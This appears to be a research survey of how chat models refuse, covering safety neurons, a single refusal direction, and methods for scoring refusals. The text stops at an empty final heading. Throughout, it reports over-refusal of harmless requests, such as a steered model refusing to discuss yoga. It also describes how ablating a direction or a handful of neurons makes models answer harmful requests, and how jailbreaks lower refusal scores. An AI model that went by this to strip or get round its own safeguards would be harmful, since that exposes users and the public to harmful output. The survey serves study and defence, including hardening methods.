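# Safety neurons and refusal thresholds in aligned language models

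## How a chat model refuses, and how its internal activity is measured

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation, and refusal is when it declines to do what its user asks. Developers train chat models to refuse so that they will not help with fraud, violence and other harm. Even after this training, models refuse some harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, and answer some harmful ones, especially when a user has reworded the request to get around the refusal (a jailbreak).

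Anyone with a model's weights can record the numbers it computes while producing a reply, and those numbers differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. Some internal quantity seems to determine whether the model refuses. A prompt "below the boundary" has too little of that quantity to trigger a refusal, so the model answers it, whether or not the request is harmful.

### From request to reply

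In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to write an article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. The model replied that it could not create content that defames a president or anyone else.

Before the model processes a request, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The template tokens that follow the request are called post-instruction tokens. Llama 3's template has five: an end-of-turn marker, three tokens that introduce the assistant, and a line break. These tokens are a convenient place to measure because they are the same for every request, so if the model's activity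 there differs between a harmful prompt and a harmless one, the difference must come from the earlier text.

Each token has its own running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and every layer of the model adds something to it. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the vector has 4,096 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. It is just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and later layers read from it what earlier ones wrote. A layer makes two additions, one after the other:

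x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. A head reads information from one token's residual stream and writes it into another's, which is how the content of a request reaches the post-instruction tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers and then compresses that list back to the original size. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" for one entry in the longer list. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Llama 2 7B, one of the models studied in the paper, has about 350,000 such neurons.

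Some researchers study neurons and others study directions, partly because of the model's architecture. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the entire space of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. No single coordinate is special, so researchers who study the residual stream look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all the coordinates. An MLP neuron's value passes through a nonlinear function, which makes the individual neuron a more natural unit to study.

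Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the prompt is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model converts that token's vector into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The first word of the reply is often a good clue to whether the model is refusing. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model family opens its refusals with a few stock phrases (Gemma's generally begin with "I"). They add up the probabilities of those opening tokens to get P and take the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). A value above zero means that a refusal opening is more likely than not. Computing the log-odds takes one run of the model and no generated text, but it doesn't capture anything that happens later in the reply.

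Chat models learn to refuse through training. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, after which it does not yet refuse reliably. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of replies labelled with the one people prefer (preference learning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those preferences and supplies a reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, without a second model. According to *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such methods often concentrate safe behaviour in refusal formulas and the earliest tokens of a reply. This is another reason to measure internal activity just before the reply starts, but also a reason for caution about how much of a model's safety the measurement captures.

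### Tools for reading and changing activations

Most of the tools are arithmetic on vectors, and a made-up residual stream of only two numbers is enough to show how they work.

To find a direction, researchers run a model on some harmful prompts and some harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. If the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1), the difference of means is (3, 4). Scaling it to length one gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). Arditi and colleagues used 128 training prompts of each kind and called the result a refusal direction. That name is slightly more specific than the method supports. A chat model refuses nearly all of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so the subtraction does not separate the harmfulness of a request from the model's refusal of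 it. Arditi and colleagues accept that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

Projection measures how much of a direction a given activation contains:

refusal score = unit direction · activation

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A new prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The average harmful prompt scores 6.4 and the average harmless one 1.4, so this prompt's score is close to the harmless average.

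A score doesn't show whether the model uses a direction. To test that, researchers have to change the model's activations. Ablation subtracts the direction's component from the activation, which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and brings the score to zero. To ablate a neuron, researchers usually set its activation to zero. With the refusal direction ablated, Llama 3 8B wrote a defamatory article it had previously refused to write. However, zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Harmless prompts in the toy example have an average score of 1.4, so ablation moves them away from their normal state too.

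Steering adds some multiple of a direction to the model's activations. Adding (3, 4) to (2, 1) gives (5, 5), which has a score of 7, beyond the harmful average. When Arditi and colleagues steered Gemma 7B this way and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

In activation patching, researchers usually run a model on two prompts, copy selected activations from one run into the other, and measure how much the next-token prediction changes. Chen and colleagues repeat the copying before every new token so that the method works over a whole reply. They also copy between models, from one that has had safety training into an earlier version that has not. If the patched model's replies become safer, the neurons whose activations were copied carry at least part of the training's effect.

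Unlike a difference of means, learned features do not depend on a contrast the researcher chose in advance. Models seem to represent more concepts in their activations than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, a problem known as superposition. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as a response to this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B. One feature is associated with requests for exact predictions of the future, and another with requests to write anonymous threats.

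A transcoder is a similar network that takes the input of an MLP and learns to predict its output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a transcoder and graphs the steps that lead to an output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Both kinds of network only approximate the original model, so a result about their features needs to be tested on the model's own activations before it counts as a result about the model.

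### Scoring a refusal

An experiment on refusal also needs a way to sort replies into refusals and answers. The simplest is phrase matching. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", appears anywhere in it. This method rarely mislabels an answer as a refusal, but it can miss many refusals. On 200 replies from 32 models, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that 93.0% of the replies flagged by phrase matching were refusals by human judgment, but that it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that it caught only 36% of the refusals in a sample of 50 replies. The missed refusals tend to be indirect. *Refusal Steering* (2025) documents that recent Chinese models often respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or leaving out relevant facts, without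 a stock apology.

The method does much better where replies are conventional. Joad and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, a set of unsafe requests mixed with harmless ones that look similar. A trained classifier called WildGuard agreed on 96.3%. Those figures exclude the roughly 11% of replies on which the human annotators disagreed, many of which asked for clarification or offered partial help. When these replies are included and labelled by majority vote, WildGuard's agreement falls to 89.5%. The precision of such labels limits how precisely researchers can place any boundary based on them.

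A harm classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, instead checks whether the reply contains harmful content. Its results can contradict those of phrase matching. After its refusal direction was ablated, Qwen 72B answered one harmful request by saying that it could not help, then gave a general outline of the steps anyway. Phrase matching counts that reply as a refusal, and the harm classifier counts it as unsafe. Llama 3 70B, after the same kind of change, was asked for proof that the Earth is flat. It said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal by the phrase list nor harmful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) made the general point that a reply without a refusal may still contain nothing useful to someone who wants to do harm.

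Harm classifiers also measure over-refusal poorly, because a polite refusal of a harmless request contains no harm to detect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that, across several versions of Gemma, Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching. The exception was the base model, which had not learned the stock refusal phrases. Its rate was 0.4% by phrase matching and 3.2% by Llama Guard.

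The third option is a judge model, a general-purpose language model that grades replies against written instructions. It can handle replies that a phrase list can't, provided someone has decided how to classify them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts empty deflections and on-topic replies that omit the harmful specifics as refusals, and puts requests for clarification in a separate "ambiguous" class. Other researchers could reasonably choose different rules, and would then get different refusal rates for the same replies.

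*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic graders on 400 human-labelled replies. The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 88.3% of them, and a judge with the StrongREJECT rubric on 89.5%. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,642 human labels, four graders did little better than chance on replies produced by jailbreak attempts. People labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the easy refusals, so the result should not be read as an error rate for ordinary replies. The same paper cites work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

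Garbled text causes the most trouble for studies of internal activity, because an intervention that is too strong can reduce a model to repeating itself. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, gave two harm classifiers the same 120 garbled replies from Gemma 2 9B. HarmBench's classifier marked 1.7% of them as harmful, and Llama Guard marked 98.3%. If "not harmful" is treated as "refused", the model refused almost everything by the first classifier and almost nothing by the second. In one of their comparisons, a 46-point difference between two interventions disappeared once they counted garbled replies as failures. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) deals with the problem by having its judge put incoherent replies in an "Invalid" class before checking for refusal.

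### Four accounts of refusal

Researchers have used these tools to support four accounts of the quantity that distinguishes refusing from answering. The accounts can overlap, because neurons write to the residual stream and a few of them could in principle produce a direction there.

- On the neuron account, which Chen and colleagues support, a small share of a model's MLP neurons produces most of its safe behaviour.
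- On the single-direction account of Arditi and colleagues, refusal depends on how far the residual stream lies along one line in activation space.
- A third account separates the recognition of harm from the refusal itself, and *HARC* (2026) offers some support for it with the finding that the two directions lie close together in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and move apart in the late ones.
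- On the many-features account, which Joad and colleagues favour, refusals of different kinds share a common core of features and add more specialised ones of their own.

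## The view that a small set of neurons produces refusal

If a small set of neurons produces refusal, copying their activity into an unsafe model should make it safer, and disabling them should stop a safe model from refusing. The same interventions on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons should have little effect. Several experiments on open models have found this pattern, but their results conflict on which neurons are responsible.

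### Copying safety from one model into another

Chen and colleagues trained three base models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, in two rounds each. The first round was supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations with AI assistants. The second was safety training with DPO on pairs of replies, one less harmful than the other. Any difference between a model before and after the second round must come from the safety training.

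Comparing neurons across two models makes sense only if each neuron has the same function in both, so the training kept the original weights fixed and learned only multipliers for the MLP activations. A neuron could become more or less active, but it still added a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream.

Next, they gave the earlier model 200 prompts, ran both models over the replies it had written, and compared each neuron's activations token by token:

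change score = √(average of (activation before − activation after)²)

The average covers every token of the replies. Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. If safety training raises a neuron's activation by 0.3 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.3 on the rest, the average change is zero but the change score is 0.3. Most neurons hardly change. In Llama 2 7B, only 876 score above 0.1.

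Chen and colleagues then ranked the neurons by score and patched the activations of the top ones from the safety-trained model into the earlier one. A separate "cost model" rated the replies, giving safer ones lower scores. On BeaverTails, a set of questions meant to draw out harmful replies, patching the top 20,000 neurons lowered Llama 2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for the safety-trained model. In Llama 2, 20,000 neurons make up 5.7% of the total, compared with 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

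Patching 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. Batches of 20,000 from further down the ranking had much less effect than the top batch. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five different random seeds, the lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

Patching the neurons also improved safety on prompts outside the dataset used to pick them, including four red-teaming sets (prompts written to draw out harmful output), one of which contained jailbreaks gathered from online platforms. Patching also worked on the base models, which had never learned to follow instructions. Llama 2's score on BeaverTails, where lower is safer, fell from 2.2 to −7.2. The patched models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

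Chen and colleagues report that patching recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. This slightly overstates the effect of patching because it includes performance the model had before safety training. On BeaverTails, patched Gemma scored −12.6 and safety-trained Gemma scored −13.6, which gives 93%. But Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, so patching recovered 4.4 points of a 5.4-point gain, or 81%. On HarmBench and the jailbreak set, patching recovered between 71% and 82% of the gain for the three models. Patching a small minority of neurons still recovered most of the effect of safety training.

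Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on models trained to be helpful. The new ranking of neurons correlated strongly with the one for safety, and the two lists had about 15,000 neurons in common. When they patched only these shared neurons with activations from the helpfulness-trained Llama 2, the safety-trained Llama 2 became more helpful and less safe. Patching in the opposite direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. This may explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training, because safety and helpfulness depend on the same neurons but require different activations. The name "safety neuron" is therefore misleading if it suggests a neuron that affects only safety.

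The training method limits what the experiment can show about where refusal is produced. Safety training could adjust only MLP activations, so its direct effects had to appear in MLP neurons. Training an ordinary chat model usually changes the attention weights too, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how full training would affect their result.

### Disabling units in a finished chat model

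Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, began with chat models that already refuse and looked for the parts they need in order to do so. They use "neuron" for any single row or column of a weight matrix, which brings in the attention heads as well as the MLPs. The importance of a neuron for a given prompt is the distance that the layer's output moves when the neuron is gone:

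importance = ‖output without the neuron − output‖

Zhao and colleagues measure a neuron's importance for a prompt by how much a layer's output changes when they set the neuron's weights to zero. If the output changes from (3, 4) to (3, 1), the neuron's importance is 3. They call a neuron active for a prompt if its importance exceeds a fixed threshold, and they call it a safety neuron if it is active for every prompt in a collection of harmful prompts.

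Disabling these neurons, about 0.5% of the total, almost eliminated refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat had an average harmful score of 4.2, meaning it answered about 4% of the requests in three harmful test sets. Disabling its safety neurons raised the score to 87.2, while disabling the same number of random neurons raised it to 6.0. Disabling safety neurons also raised the score from 19.0 to 82.8 in Llama 3 8B and from 36.7 to 86.5 in Mistral 7B. The models could still do other tasks. Llama 2's average on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell only from 36.5 to 34.8, compared with 35.6 when random neurons were disabled.

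The loss of safety is also sudden. As Zhao and colleagues disabled more neurons, the harmful score changed little at first, then rose sharply at 0.3% of neurons in Llama 2, 0.15% in Llama 3 and 0.1% in Mistral. One explanation is redundancy, where the remaining neurons can still produce refusals until too few are left. But a gradual change inside the model could also cause the jump. If each disabled neuron slightly lowers an internal refusal score, the replies will stay the same until the score falls below the threshold for refusal, and then many of them will change at once.

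### Training and activating the neurons

If a few units control refusal, training only those units should be enough to strengthen it. Zhao and colleagues do this with Safety Neuron Tuning (SN-Tune), which updates only the safety neurons in one pass over 50 examples of harmful requests with refusals. In Llama 3 8B, the average harmful score across plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak fell from 65.5 to 2.0. In the Llama 2 base model, which has had no safety training, it fell from 98.8 to 5.3. General test scores held steady or rose slightly.

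The training experiment is weaker evidence for the neuron account than the disabling experiment. Its main comparison is with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to interrupt itself when it starts producing harmful output, rather than with training an equal number of random units. Fifty examples of refusal might teach a model to refuse through many different small sets of weights.

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025) propose a similar defence, SafeTuning, in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*. They look only at MLP neurons and measure the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output by multiplying its activation by the length of the vector it writes. They keep the neurons with the largest contributions on harmful prompts and discard any that also rank highly on harmless ones. The model then writes its own refusals to a few hundred harmful requests, and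 training on these examples updates only the selected neurons and the weights that feed them. SafeTuning lowered the success rate of jailbreaks further than four other defences did in the models they tried. Discarding the neurons that ranked highly on both kinds of prompt was necessary because interfering with them damaged the model's general performance.

In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) activated safety neurons without any training. They compared every MLP unit's activation on 200 harmful prompts with its activation on 200 harmless ones, using a statistical test that limits the expected share of false positives. They dropped units that were also highly active on exam questions and kept the 2,500 that best separated the two sets of prompts, which is about a quarter of one percent of the units in Qwen2.5 7B. Then they fixed each of these units at its average activation on harmful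 prompts, so that no rewording of a request could lower it. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43.0% to 0.8% in Llama 2 7B, from 33.1% to 0.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 24.1% to 1.7% in Qwen2.5 7B.

High activity in these units clearly pushes a model towards refusal, but it doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The altered models kept the units at their harmful-prompt level whatever the user asked, yet they refused only between 12.5% and 31.3% of harmless questions, so something else about the request must also affect the outcome. Refusing that many harmless questions is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model, and *Tripwire* deals with it by adding a detector that activates the units only for suspicious prompts.

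### How few neurons are enough

Researchers at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks report a much smaller set. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, use a measure similar to the log-odds of a refusal opening. Their "logit gap" is the average score the model gives to words that open a refusal, minus the average for words that open an answer. To find the neurons behind the gap, they run the model on a harmful prompt and again on an altered version in which the harm is harder for the model to recognise. Each MLP neuron then gets a score:

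importance = coupling × change in activation

A neuron's coupling is the direct effect of one unit of its activation on the gap, computed directly from the weights. If a neuron has a coupling of 0.5 and its activation falls by 4, it lowers the gap by 2. A neuron with zero coupling scores zero, however much the alteration changes its activation.

In Qwen3-4B, the 50 highest-scoring neurons make up 0.014% of the model's 350,208 MLP neurons, and all lie in the last seven of its 36 layers. Ablating them reduced the gap by 64% on the prompts Liu and colleagues used to find them and by 57% on 200 new prompts. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the highest-scoring neurons' activations from harmful prompts into six harmless prompts made the model refuse all six.

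However, ablating these neurons rarely made the model comply with harmful requests. Of its replies to 520 such requests, 80% changed format, but only three complied, and all three contained disclaimers. In 57% of cases, a warning that the request was illegal or unethical replaced a stock refusal. Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control which refusal template the model uses, not whether it refuses. The model still gave warnings when they ablated 500 neurons.

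The results depend partly on how replies are scored. In another test with the same model, Liu and colleagues ablated the top 50 neurons and counted 12 of 14 refusals as flipped to compliance, judging by the first 60 tokens of each reply. A reply that no longer opens with a refusal may look compliant if the grader sees only the beginning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues scored replies by keywords, so part of the rise they reported from 4.2 to 87.2 could be refusals that had lost their usual wording.

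Liu and colleagues went on to compare 13 models from four families. Their "FFN/Skip ratio" describes how late a model computes its refusal:

ratio = size of the last layer's contribution to the gap / size of the gap signal already in the residual stream

A high ratio means that much of the signal appears only in the last layer, where ablating a few neurons can still remove it. A low ratio means that the signal has mostly formed in earlier layers. Across the 13 models, the ratio explained 81% of the variance in how far the gap fell after ablation. In Qwen3-4B the gap fell by 61% in this comparison. In Gemma 2 9B it did not fall, however many neurons were ablated.

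Unit 42, the company's threat research group, says the ratio explains 81% of the variance in how vulnerable each model's safety behaviour was to a small change, and suggests using it as a score for how fragile a model's safety is. But the experiment measured only the scores of a few possible first words, and Qwen3-4B shows that those scores can change a lot while the model still withholds harmful content. Some models also fall far from the trend. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B both lost 39% of the gap, although their ratios were 0.62 and 0.20. A version of the ratio that counted only the MLP's own output explained just 52% of the variance, so much of the ratio's predictive power comes from signals that reach the last layer through attention.

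Apple researchers Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report the smallest number so far in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*. They found that in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single neuron can determine whether the model refuses.

The counts range from one to 20,000 partly because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted the neurons needed to give safe behaviour to a model that lacked it, while most of the others counted the neurons needed to disrupt behaviour that was already there. A process that depends on thousands of neurons can still fail when one important neuron changes, so disrupting refusal by changing one neuron doesn't show that this neuron produces refusal on its own.

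### Whether these are the same neurons

The studies define "neuron" differently, use different comparisons to find neurons, and find them in different parts of the model. They also differ on whether the neurons have any visible connection to words of refusal. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds a variant that covers only attention.

| Study | What counts as a neuron | Comparison used to select it | Where the neurons lie | Words they promote |
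|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One MLP activation | Same model before and after safety training | Mostly late layers in Llama 2 and Mistral; first and last layers in Gemma | Food words, conjunctions, brackets; no safety words |
| Zhao and colleagues | A row or column of any weight matrix | None: harmful prompts only | Mostly attention; early layers matter most | – |
| Zhao, Ke and Huang | One MLP activation and the vector it writes | Harmful prompts against harmless ones | Middle to late layers | Refusal words, when added together |
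| Zhang and colleagues | A row or column of an attention matrix | Harmful prompts against harmless ones | Attention, the only part searched | – |
| *Tripwire* | One output of the matrices that feed the MLP's activations | Harmful prompts against harmless ones and exam questions | Middle to upper layers; almost none in early ones | – |
| Liu and colleagues | One MLP activation | Harmful prompt against an altered version | Last seven of 36 layers in Qwen3-4B | Selected for their effect on refusal openings |

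Some of the disagreement about location comes from the methods. Three of the studies in the table searched only MLPs after training had finished, and one searched only attention. Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their direct effect on the output. This favours late layers, because early neurons affect the output mostly through later layers.

Zhao and colleagues searched the whole model, and in Llama 2 they found 77% of the safety neurons in attention. They also disabled the safety neurons layer by layer. When they started from the bottom, safety was almost gone after the first 10 layers in Llama 2 and Mistral and after the first 16 in Llama 3. When they started from the top, it broke down only after they had disabled nearly all of the safety neurons. This shows that the models need the early neurons to refuse, but they may need them simply to understand the request. Zhao and colleagues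 suggest that most safety neurons are in attention because recognising a threat is mainly a matter of understanding.

Other evidence points to the middle of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes transplanting weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 had the strongest effect of any local block. But transplanting more safety-trained blocks sometimes made the model refuse fewer malicious prompts, which is hard to explain if refusal comes from a fixed set of neurons that each contribute a little.

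These locations could all belong to one process, in which early attention collects information about the request's meaning, middle layers represent the request as harmful, and late MLP neurons determine the wording of the refusal. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the larger weight changes between the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B were all in attention, with none at the 50 neurons they had identified, so training may have changed the inputs to those neurons. But none of these studies traces the whole process in a single model.

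The missing comparison with harmless prompts is a more serious problem for Zhao and colleagues. Under their rule as stated, a unit that the model needs for every English sentence would qualify as a safety neuron, because it would be active for every harmful prompt. The small drop in general test scores suggests that their list does not consist mainly of such units. But when Zhang and colleagues used a similar importance measure to pick the top 3% of attention units for harmful prompts and for normal ones, the two lists overlapped by more than 90%.

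After Zhang and colleagues excluded the common units, disabling the remaining ones still raised the average rate of harmful answers from 15.6% to 41.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 30.2% to 67.0% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling random units made little difference. They used a judge model to check whether each reply fulfilled the harmful request, so the loss of refusal phrases cannot account for the increase. This is probably the best evidence that disabling a small set of units leads to harmful answers and not just to different wording.

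Zhao and colleagues also found that training Llama 2 7B Chat on school mathematics raised its harmful score from 0 to 41. When they applied SN-Tune beforehand, the score still rose to 38. They reasoned that mathematics training was altering safety neurons that the model also uses for general language. When they limited the safety training to neurons not used for general language, the score after mathematics training was 26. They could not get it to zero because there were too few such neurons.

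If a model had a single set of safety neurons, different collections of harmful prompts should lead to roughly the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this by running Zhao and colleagues' method on ten collections. They divided the number of neurons that appeared in all ten lists by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical lists would give a ratio of 1. The ratio ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 across four models. It fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after they removed neurons that were also important for harmless instructions.

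This measure is strict because a neuron must appear in all ten lists to count. Nine of the collections came from the same source, and in Llama 3 8B the overlap had nearly levelled off by the time the ninth was added. Adding the tenth, which came from a different source, cut the overlap by 24%. The lists therefore depend on the kind of harmful prompt as well as on the model.

*NeST* (2026) reports a much more stable result, with about 90% overlap between the safety neurons found using two harmful datasets. This does not directly conflict with the results from Li and colleagues, because *NeST* selects neurons with a classifier and compares two datasets rather than ten. Overlap also tends to be higher when a list contains many general-purpose neurons, as the drop in Li and colleagues' figures shows. Safety neurons can also differ between types of harm. When Liu and colleagues repeated their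 search with prompts about suicide, a third of the top 50 neurons were new, and the most important neuron from the general list was not in the top 500.

Even a small overlap in safety neurons between languages can be important. Zhao and colleagues compared safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, found that the overlap was typically below 30%, and concluded that safety does not transfer between languages. That conclusion is too strong, because Zhang and colleagues increased harmful answers by disabling only the safety units that another language shares with English. Across languages such as Thai, Bengali and Nepali, the rate of harmful answers rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling all the safety units caused much larger increases, so each language seems to rely on some units of its own as well. The overlap may also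 depend on depth. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds almost no overlap between languages in the safety features of early layers and considerably more in the middle ones.

Researchers can check which words an MLP neuron's fixed vector makes more likely. Chen and colleagues did this for their top safety neurons in Llama 2 and found no safety-related words. One neuron promotes words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets. Chen and colleagues say they have identified which neurons affect safety but not how those neurons do it.

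Zhao, Ke and Huang got a more readable result by combining the neurons. They multiplied each neuron's vector by its average activation on harmful prompts, summed the results within a layer, and looked up the words closest to the total. From about the tenth layer of Llama 2 onwards, these included "Impossible" and "Cannot". Harmless prompts gave words such as "Answer" and "Execute", but also "Safety". The two findings are compatible if each neuron contributes a little towards refusal and much that is unrelated, and the unrelated parts largely cancel out in the sum. The meaning would then lie in the total that the neurons write to the residual stream. Subtracting the harmless total from the harmful one gives a direction much like the one that Arditi and colleagues found without looking at individual neurons.

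## The view that one direction in activation space decides refusal

Arditi and colleagues argue that a single direction in the residual stream determines whether a model refuses. They tested this on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### Choosing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless training prompts and computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and every post-instruction token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions.

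They then tested the candidates on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation prompts. They chose the one whose removal most reduced the log-odds of a refusal opening on the harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the direction had to make refusal more likely than not on the harmless prompts. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged. The direction also could not come from the last layers, where it might only represent a word such as "I", so that removing it would stop the model from writing "I cannot" without affecting whatever had led it to refuse. This risk is real, since Liu and colleagues found 50 late neurons in Qwen3-4B that mostly changed the wording of refusals.

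This procedure selects a direction for its effect on refusal, so the direction has to be tested on prompts that weren't used to select it. Arditi and colleagues kept their test requests separate for this purpose. They describe their method as a set of heuristics that is probably not optimal, and their result as an "existence proof". A better method might find a different direction, or more than one.

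### Removing and adding the direction

In the first test, they removed the direction at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The models refused nearly all of the requests without this intervention and far fewer with it. They also produced far more replies that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, so the change went beyond dropping apologies.

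In the second test, they added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B's refusal to discuss yoga comes from this test. Adding the direction at one layer was enough because the residual stream carries it forward to all later layers. If they removed it at only one layer, later layers could write it back in.

Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points, and some went up. But all five models scored lower, by 1.0 to 3.5 points, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The direction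 therefore seems to affect some answers as well as refusals.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" is too strong for Llama 2, whose default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) contains explicit safety guidelines. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9% of 159 requests with no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with the default one. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Llama 2 must have some other way to withhold harmful content, or the system prompt must change which direction matters.

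The tests require access to a model's activations, and Arditi and colleagues did not run them on any proprietary model. They warn that their findings may not apply to proprietary models or to models larger than those they tested. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that steering also changes refusal in LLaDA 8B, a different kind of language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

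### One scale for every prompt

If refusal depends on one direction, it depends on one number, the refusal score, and every prompt has a position on the same scale. The simplest rule that connects the score to the model's behaviour is a threshold:

refuse if (unit direction · activation) > τ

Here τ is the score at the refusal boundary. In the earlier two-number example, harmless prompts have an average score of 1.4 and harmful ones 6.4. Removing the direction gives every prompt a score of 0, so the model answers all of them. Adding the difference of means, (3, 4), raises every score by 5. The average harmless prompt then scores 6.4, the same as the average harmful one did originally, and the model refuses it. On this view, over-refusal happens when a harmless request scores too high, and a jailbreak works by making a harmful request score too low. Arditi and colleagues observed one adversarial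 suffix lowering scores in this way.

The two tests are consistent with a threshold but can't show where it is, since any value of τ between 1.4 and 6.4 would predict the same results for the average prompts. They also can't show whether the change from answering to refusing is sudden or gradual, because that requires prompts with intermediate scores.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity ten times each and grouped the questions by how often the model refused. They measured cosine similarity, which is the refusal score divided by the length of the activation. Harmless prompts averaged about 0.03 and clearly harmful ones about 0.34. The questions that the model refused in most runs averaged only 0.11 to 0.12, less than a third of the way from the harmless average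 to the harmful one. Questions it refused less often scored lower still. If Llama 3.1 8B has a refusal boundary on this scale, it is probably much closer to the harmless average than to the harmful one.

When the same questions were multiple-choice and the model was told to reply with a letter, their scores fell to between 0.035 and 0.038 and the model almost never refused. A prompt's score therefore depends on its format as well as its subject. The pattern was much weaker in Qwen3-8B, where scores in both formats were close to zero, so Epifantsev and colleagues treat that model's results as only suggestive.

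### How neurons add up to a direction

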